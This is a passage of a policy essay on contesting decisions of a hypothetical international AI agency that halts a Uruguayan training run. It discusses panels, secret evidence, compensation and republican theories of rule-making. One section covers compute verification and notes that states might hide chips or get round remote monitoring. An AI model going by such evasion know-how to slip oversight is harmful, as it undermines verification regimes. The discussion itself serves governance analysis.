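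Compensation should not depend on the agency having done something wrong. The Law of the Sea Convention makes the Seabed Authority liable for damage from its wrongful acts, but a similar rule would give Uruguay nothing, because the 12-day halt was reasonable on the evidence. A better model is the way many governments compensate farmers whose healthy animals they slaughter to stop an epidemic. Neither side has done anything wrong, but the farmer should not bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else. The panel could reduce the payment if the state had caused the halt by hiding something.

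Twelve days may be optimistic, since Ecuador's fisheries panel took 41 days. NORI applied to the Seabed Disputes Chamber on 5 June 2026, and the Chamber issued its order on 18 July, 43 days later, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). But even 43 days would be much better for the university than six months without an answer.

### Why the halt should stay in force

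Although Uruguay was innocent, the panel left the run halted while it investigated, because wrongly letting it resume could do far more harm than wrongly keeping it halted.

A wrongful halt is fairly cheap. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so Uruguay's 256 would cost about $8 million. If the chips stay useful for four years, 12 idle days waste about $66,000 of their value. Wages and delays add to that, but the agency can pay for most of the loss, and the university keeps its half-trained model. Wrongly letting a dangerous run continue might produce a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or one that its developers could not control. No payment would undo that, and once people had copied the model, nobody could be sure of deleting every copy.

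Halting a run is better on average when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × H, where p is the probability that the run is dangerous, R is the harm from a dangerous run, and H is the harm from a wrongful halt. This is the same as p being greater than H/(R + H). If R is a thousand times H, a halt makes sense whenever the probability that the run is dangerous is above about 0.1 percent.

A halt need not last forever, because inspections change the estimated chance of disaster. Suppose the message suggests a 20 percent chance of a secret project, and one such project in a hundred would end in disaster. The chance of disaster is then 0.2 percent, and the agency is right to halt the run. If inspectors who would detect a secret project nine times out of ten then find nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 2.4 percent and the chance of disaster to about 0.02 percent, so the panel should lift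 the halt.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. Someone who thought R was a million times H would keep the run halted even after a clean inspection. If R were large enough, any rumour would justify stopping any run for good. Governments disagree too much about R for a panel to work out the standard of proof case by case, so the treaty has to set it in advance.

The standard of proof could rise with time and with the severity of the measure. For the first seven days, the agency would need only a credible reason to suspect this particular run. To keep the halt after that, it would have to meet the test the Ombudsperson uses for the al-Qaida list, a reasonable and credible basis, in light of the inspection and Uruguay's reply. To confiscate chips, it would have to show that a violation was more likely than not. The agency should carry the burden of proof throughout,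 since Uruguay cannot prove that a machine does not exist. But Uruguay has to open its buildings and records, and if it refuses, the panel may assume they contain evidence of a violation.

Because wrongly letting a run continue could do more harm than wrongly halting one, the panel should almost never let a suspect run continue during a review. It can still give the state substantial interim relief, as the judges did for NORI without suspending the inquiry. It should also be able to stop the agency, or another member, from destroying chips, deleting the saved model or bombing the centre before the panel rules. Those acts are hard to reverse too, and they are much less urgent once the run is halted.

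Compensation does not cover every harm a halt causes. Patients may wait longer for a diagnosis, and researchers who leave may not come back. Halts should therefore be short even when the agency can easily afford long ones.

### Who reads the secret evidence?

The cleared lawyer is modelled on Britain's special advocates. The Law Gazette explains that these are security-cleared lawyers who represent people excluded from court hearings on secret evidence. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. This rule could have ruined Uruguay's defence, because the lawyer had the message but only people in Uruguay knew about the weather service. The panel avoided this by revealing the suspicion of a second computer.

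British courts rarely use this procedure, and it is slow. The government applied for it 12 times in the year to June 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). One case was about a national security order requiring the investment company LetterOne to sell a broadband firm. The government asked for secret hearings in April 2023, and the court gave judgment in November 2024. Most of the first ten months were spent deciding whether to use secret evidence and what to withhold. The chipmaker Nexperia challenged a similar order to sell a factory in Wales. Its case was still open in June 2025, by which time it had sold the factory. A standing panel with lawyers given security clearance in advance could avoid much of this delay.

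A harder problem is protecting the lawyers from the people whose evidence they criticize. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those in practice, refused new appointments because the government was not giving them enough support (UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024)). In January 2026, government staff went to the office of Rachel Toney, an advocate who was using secret papers from one case to argue another, took the papers from her safe and deleted her notes from her laptop. One of the staff belonged to the legal team opposing her, according to Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office*. The judge strongly criticized this, though he held that Toney should have asked for permission to reuse the papers and said he would have given it.

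An AI agency might be tempted to do the same to a lawyer who embarrassed it, so the panel should keep the papers and employ the lawyers itself. Governments would still control the security clearances, so each lawyer would need clearance from several of them. A government that withdrew a clearance should have to give the panel its reasons.

A government might also refuse to show its intelligence to the panel at all. The agency should then be able to rely on it for only the first seven days. In Kadi's second case, the EU's judges similarly refused to let the authorities rely on evidence the court had not seen. If a government chose to protect its source, a dangerous run might start again, though inspectors could stay at the centre to watch it. That risk is probably worth taking, because otherwise any government on the council could stop a rival's research by claiming to have secret intelligence.

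### Could Uruguay check the agency's claims?

Some claims are easy to check. Suppose the agency said that Uruguay's declared chips had broken the ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. By the treaty's count, an H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Twenty days is about 1.73 million seconds, so 256 chips could perform at most

256 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 1.73 × 10^6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 operations,

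which is less than half the limit. Any engineer at the centre could refute the claim in a few minutes.

A claim about hidden chips is much harder to refute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking what states do with large numbers of AI chips, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. States could "eventually" verify compliance this way, but only after significant progress on several research problems. The same tools could protect an innocent state. If the centre's chips had kept a tamper-proof record of their work, Uruguay could have shown at once that they were not sharing a training run with another machine. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring technology probably has security holes that would let owners get round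 it. Until engineers fix these, the agency will have some reason to doubt even an honest state's records.

The agency can also misread what it sees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that one of the core difficulties is working out what AI chips are doing when their owner may be trying to deceive the inspectors. It concludes that verification is likely feasible but needs some participation from the countries under inspection. So when small states negotiate the treaty, they could ask for their own copy of everything the monitoring devices record in return for accepting them.

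Claims about what a model can do are the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before it is trained, which is why they would limit computing power instead. The agency could test a half-trained model, but MIRI's draft lets it decide whether to tell a state which tests it ran and whether to summarize the results. If a summary said only that the model was alarmingly good at biology, Uruguay could not contest that finding unless someone saw the questions and repeated the test. The agency might have good reason to keep the questions secret, so Uruguay would need a cleared engineer as well as a cleared lawyer.

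Few people could do that job. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. Uruguay might have none of them. An advisory centre could hire a few for all small states to share, although many would come from American or Chinese companies and would have to stay out of cases involving a former employer.

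Uruguay would also need computers to test its own model, and the agency has just halted work on the country's only large computing cluster. An order to halt a training run should therefore let the university use some of the chips to run the saved copy of the model while inspectors watch.

### Would states use appeals to obstruct?

A state that was hiding something would gain little time by appealing, because its run stays halted until the panel lifts the order. The agency has more reason to delay, so the deadlines apply mainly to it. A large state with a hundred data centres could still overwhelm the three panel members by contesting every order, which Uruguay could not do with one centre.

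It is often unclear whether a complainant is obstructing or defending itself. Nauru told the International Seabed Authority's Council that it wanted seabed governance to be fair and workable for small island states, according to PINA. Greenpeace Canada (2026) described the litigation as a Canadian mining company's challenge to an investigation of its subsidiaries. Both descriptions are accurate. The judges could protect the companies' right to answer without stopping the investigation, so they did not have to choose between the two. The Authority said afterwards, in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, that it would continue to carry out its mandate.

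Limits on appeals would reduce the abuse, but each would also cost honest states something.

The panel could hear only complaints about how the agency applied its rules. That would keep it from becoming a second council, but it would not help Uruguay if the agency lowered the training limit overnight for a bad reason, because the panel could only confirm that the run was above the new limit. Letting a quarter of the members together ask the panel whether a new limit was lawful could reduce this problem. Members of the Seabed Authority can already ask for an opinion on a proposal before its Assembly in this way.

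A short filing deadline would favour governments with lawyers on call. Ecuador's late letter to the South Pacific fisheries organization shows how easily a small government can miss a deadline. Halt orders would avoid this problem if they lapsed unless the agency asked the panel to confirm them, because the agency would then have to start the case. Uruguay would face a deadline only if it wanted compensation, and it could reasonably have several months to file that claim.

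A ban on repeated challenges needs the most care when the evidence is secret. Uruguay might lose its first hearing and learn only months later that the agency was looking for a second computer. It should then be able to bring another challenge based on its weather service, even though the service had been there all along, because Uruguay had no reason to mention it before. The ban should also apply to the agency. If the panel lifts a halt, the agency should not be able to impose it again because of the same message.

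It would be better for the treaty to have each side bear its own costs, except in cases of plain abuse, than to make the loser pay the other side's. The threat of a large bill would deter Uruguay far more than it would deter the United States. The Seabed Authority asked for its costs from NORI and the other company that sued it, but the judges had each side bear its own.

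## Is recourse enough without an equal share in making the rules?

The independent panel in the Uruguay example can lift a halt within days, but it cannot change the training limit. Suppose the agency's leading members lower the limit from 10^24 operations to 10^23, and the university's model needs about 3 × 10^23. Uruguay would lose its complaint even after a prompt and fair hearing, because the model exceeds the new limit.

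If states are entitled only to contest decisions (editorial control), Uruguay has no complaint left. If they are also entitled to a share in making the rules (authorial control), the agency had already wronged Uruguay when a few other governments chose the number. Philosophers who share Pettit's ideal of freedom disagree about which standard applies to international bodies.

### The case for recourse alone

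Pettit wants citizens to control their own government through both elections and contestation, but he argues that the lack of elections matters less at the international level. In his view, international bodies mainly lack a way for others to contest their decisions, and governments can provide one. Governments know how to set up a tribunal, but nobody has a workable plan for electing the IAEA's Board by a worldwide vote.

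Recourse to a tribunal should appeal to a small state such as Uruguay. Its one vote in 190 would hardly ever decide a result, but a tribunal could rule in its favour even if the other 189 members disagreed.

Under Pettit's test, a government does not dominate its citizens if people who lose out can put it down to tough luck. If the government builds a prison near your house, you should be able to see it much like a flood, with no reason to suspect that officials were hostile to you or favoured someone else. Uruguay might accept a lower training limit in the same way if the limit applied to every country and the agency had explained the reasons for it.

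Pettit also thinks that international agencies threaten states less than other states and corporations do. Agencies rarely have soldiers, and most depend on their members for money. A powerful neighbour can raise tariffs on a small state, and a large company can threaten to close its factories there, but the IAEA can do neither. A small state may therefore want an agency strong enough to restrain its neighbours, and giving every member a say in every decision could make the agency weaker.

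Tribunals are also only one kind of control. In *International Representation by State-independent Bodies*, Pettit mentions independent auditing, strict appointment procedures, and a duty to give public-interest reasons for decisions. Uruguay could benefit from all of these without a vote.

### Arguing on other people's terms

In 1997 India lost a WTO dispute with the United States because it lacked the secure legal system for accepting patent applications on medicines that WTO rules required. India had opposed bringing patents into trade law when the negotiations began in the 1980s, since patents would make medicines more expensive for its people. India got a panel hearing and an appeal, but the judges could decide only what the rule required, not whether poor countries should have such a rule.

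Judges also leave most choices within the rules to the organization, often for good reasons. For example, the fisheries experts who heard Ecuador's case let the members decide how to share out the fish. The EU's judges went further when they annulled the truck rule because the legislators did not know enough about its effects. With the same power, the AI panel could send the new limit back because nobody had considered medical research, but the agency's council could then commission a study and adopt the same limit again.

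Pettit's own account of control requires more than a right to object. He argues that officials keep to shared standards because those who promote policies that violate these standards will "face opposition and dismissal". Small states can oppose the permanent members of a council but cannot dismiss them.

An older republican idea also suggests that recourse alone is not enough. Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory* quotes the historian Quentin Skinner's definition of a free state as one that acts on the will of its own citizens and does not depend on anyone else's. A state that may only complain about rules made by others falls short of this, however fairly the judges treat it. But no binding body can let each member opt out at will, so the most a state can ask for is an equal say in what the members decide together.

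The philosopher James Bohman argues that people avoid domination only if they can initiate deliberation, including about the rules themselves, as well as respond to what others have decided. The ability to initiate matters most when an agency has done nothing. Suppose Uruguay wants a separate, higher limit for models trained only on medical images. Nobody has asked the agency for one, so there is no decision to appeal.

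African governments used a power of this kind in 2001, during the AIDS epidemic, when they asked the WTO's council on intellectual property to hold a special discussion about access to medicines. They did not need a majority to start the discussion because they had the right to put the subject on the agenda. That November, all WTO members declared that the patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health, and confirmed that a government could license local manufacturers without the patent owner's consent. A WTO dispute panel could not have issued such a declaration.

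### Power that leaves nothing to appeal

A state can lose control of its choices without any agency making a decision. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, gives the example of a multinational company that could move its factories elsewhere. Governments keep wages and labour standards low to attract it, or lower them to keep it. The company doesn't need to threaten to leave, because governments know it can. The same thing happens when countries cut taxes to compete for investment.

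Uruguay could end up in this position with AI. If its hospitals come to depend on an American company's model for reading scans, the government may hesitate to tax the company or regulate how it uses patients' data. The lower training limit would make this worse by stopping the university from building an alternative. Uruguay could complain to the panel about the limit, but not about its dependence on the company, because that dependence isn't something anyone decided.

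A broader criticism is that Pettit understands domination too narrowly, as something that identifiable agents impose on purpose or through negligence, and that he exaggerates how separate peoples are and how well a state can protect its citizens by itself. On this view, the global market can leave a country at other people's mercy even if no single company or government is to blame.

Pettit has a partial answer. He holds that only agents can dominate, which is a reasonable way to keep the idea of domination from covering every misfortune. He also accepts that some structures make domination easier and that fighting it will often mean changing those structures first, and he wants states to unite against the power of multinational companies. But changing a market requires somebody to write new rules, such as a minimum tax or a duty to keep supplying hospitals, and a right to challenge existing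 decisions won't produce them.

This also weakens Pettit's argument about which bodies are most dangerous. If other states and corporations threaten Uruguay more than agencies do, then it most needs a share in making the agencies' rules, because agencies are among the few places where it could help restrain those states and corporations.

Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni draw a similar conclusion, which they call republican internationalism. They want states to remain the main place where people govern themselves, and they think this now requires stronger international institutions under the states' joint control. At the WTO, they argue, poor and weak states mostly take rules made by others. In the 2024 article, Ronzoni compares this arrangement to a democracy whose citizens are whole peoples. These peoples would govern together only on matters that affect their joint freedom, for example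 by limiting the movement of capital so that elected governments can still set their own policies.

Other republicans want to go further. *Free states for free citizens!?* contrasts this focus on states with the views of Bohman and José Luis Martí, who favour more global forms of deliberation and decision-making, possibly including a world federation. Uruguay's hospitals or researchers might then have their own voice. That would help people whose government ignored them, but such a system seems unlikely to be ready in time for an AI treaty.

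### The imbalance problem

Giving states an equal share is hard because they are so unequal, which is the root of Pettit's imbalance problem. If each state has one vote, the many weak states have control. The UN's 129 smallest members can form a two-thirds majority of its 193 states but have less than a tenth of the world's people. Basing votes on money or economic size, as the IMF does, gives control to the few strong states.

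Pettit relies on shared standards of argument and on coalitions of weaker states to address this problem, which he does not think any voting formula can solve. If governments have to defend a rule with reasons that all of them accept as relevant, a strong state cannot simply say that the rule suits it. He notes that most states claim to want a world of free peoples, and he expects those that openly disregard that aim to lose influence. He is less confident about global organizations. Strong states may have too much influence over them, so he thinks it may be essential for weaker states to resist together.

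He judges success by whether governments can speak frankly to one another. A delegate from Uruguay should be able to tell an American delegate that a proposal is unfair without seeming to beg, and the American should not sound domineering.

The law of the sea shows how far a coalition can get. In the 1970s and early 1980s, developing countries used their numbers to win a treaty that required seabed mining companies to share their technology. The United States voted against the treaty in 1982 and stayed out, as did several other rich countries at first. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the technology requirement and to reserve a seat for the largest economy on the Council of the International Seabed Authority. The coalition kept many of its gains, including one vote per member in the Authority's Assembly, but the United States got much of what it wanted and still did not join.

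Something similar happened after the African success on medicines. The United States put stricter patent protection into trade agreements with individual countries, such as Morocco. Morocco had been one of many countries at the WTO, but it negotiated the 2004 agreement alone.

Pettit's coalition remedy therefore works best when strong states have much to lose by leaving. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging example. Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer if the rest of the world kept increasing its use of these chemicals. China and India held back from joining, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China and India are not small states, but smaller developing countries could use the fund too.

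An AI agency might resemble either case. The leading powers would want every country to join, because a company could move a banned training run to a country outside the agency, and this would give Uruguay something to bargain with. But a country cannot train a large model without advanced chips, and a few suppliers make nearly all of them. If the leading powers can enforce their limits by withholding chips or threatening sanctions, they do not need Uruguay's consent, and a coalition of countries like Uruguay has much less to offer.

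Coalitions also have to hold together. A small country with cheap electricity might defect in return for a promise of data centres, just as countries undercut one another's taxes. In her 2024 article, Ronzoni admits that this sort of competition breeds distrust, but she is cautiously optimistic. She has in mind solidarity like that of striking workers, who stand together because none of them can win alone. It does not require countries to become one people or to care about foreigners as much as about their own citizens.

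Before talks on an AI treaty began, small states would need an organization like the union that striking workers usually have, with regular meetings and some money. Otherwise the leading powers could make each of them an offer in private.

### What each side would ask of an AI agency

Suppose the United States and China set the agency's limits between them, as they would in the revised treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, and let their own companies train larger models under licence. The agency gives Uruguay a panel, a cleared lawyer and compensation for mistakes.

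Someone who thinks recourse is enough could still object to this. Uruguay can hardly accept a limit as bad luck when the governments that chose it have exempted their own companies. The agency would have to publish its reasons for each limit and apply the same test to every licence applicant. The panel could strike down a limit that discriminated without a good reason, and a group of smaller states could ask for a ruling before a new limit took effect, though none of these measures would give Uruguay a vote.

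These demands would stop the worst abuses, but they would not help with a limit that was the same for everyone and suited some countries far better than others. A ban on all training runs above 10^23 operations, for example, would protect any company that had already trained a larger model and could keep selling it from new competitors. Because the ban would apply equally to every country, the panel might find no discrimination.

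Laborde and Ronzoni's approach would therefore require joint control of the limits. Council seats alone would not provide this if the leading powers could outvote everyone else. The Montreal Protocol has a better rule for tightening its limits on chemicals. A vote binds even those who opposed it, but it needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The original rule required the winning side to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the biggest users. In practice the members have usually decided by consensus, but each group knows it could block a vote.

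An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the states with frontier AI companies and of the states without them. Uruguay would not have a veto, but the leading powers would need the support of most countries like it. They might, for example, offer the university access to a licensed model in return for support for a lower limit. If only the United States and China counted as frontier states, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is two. This would be a real advantage for them, but they may not join without it.

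For Bohman, the right to put proposals on the agenda would matter most. The agency's council would have to debate and vote on each proposal within a fixed time, since a right to make suggestions is worth little if nobody has to answer them. In the EU, a million citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law, but the Commission can decline. The council might still reject Uruguay's proposal for a higher limit for medical models, but its members would have to say why. Proposals might need ten sponsoring states, so that 190 governments don't overload the agenda.

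Critics who worry about markets would ask for more, such as a rule that AI companies cannot cut off a country's hospitals over a political dispute. The agency would then need power over companies as well as governments. Its founders may not want to give it that power, particularly over their own companies.

Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, argues that republicans want institutions that avoid concentrating power, bring informal power under control, and keep citizens active and watchful. These aims often conflict at the global level. An agency strong enough to control the largest AI companies would hold great power. Spreading that power among many states and chambers would make it safer, but few Uruguayans could then follow what the agency was doing or know whom to blame.

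Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, thinks that debates like this one neglect republicans' traditional reliance on virtuous and patriotic citizens, and that this reliance biases their theory towards the status quo. That is a reason to be cautious about a distant agency, but it is an equally good reason not to let two foreign governments run one. Uruguayans can vote out a minister who represents them badly on the agency's council, but not an American or Chinese official.

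A right to complain about how the agency applies the limits is not enough, because the limits determine who may build AI and who has to buy it. The small states should at least be able to propose changes to the limits and, together, to block permanent changes. But an equal vote on every decision would be a mistake. Most halt orders are too urgent for a debate among 190 governments, and a government could use its vote to protect its own companies.

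The leading powers could reasonably fear that this would leave the agency unable to tighten a limit in an emergency. A small council could tighten it at once for a few months, after which the old limit would return unless both groups approved the new one. Ronzoni's 2017 article suggests a similar caution about global institutions, since small steps are easier to reverse. But restoring the stricter limit later would not remove a model that someone trained after it lapsed, so the treaty should let the council renew an emergency limit once if the vote was late.
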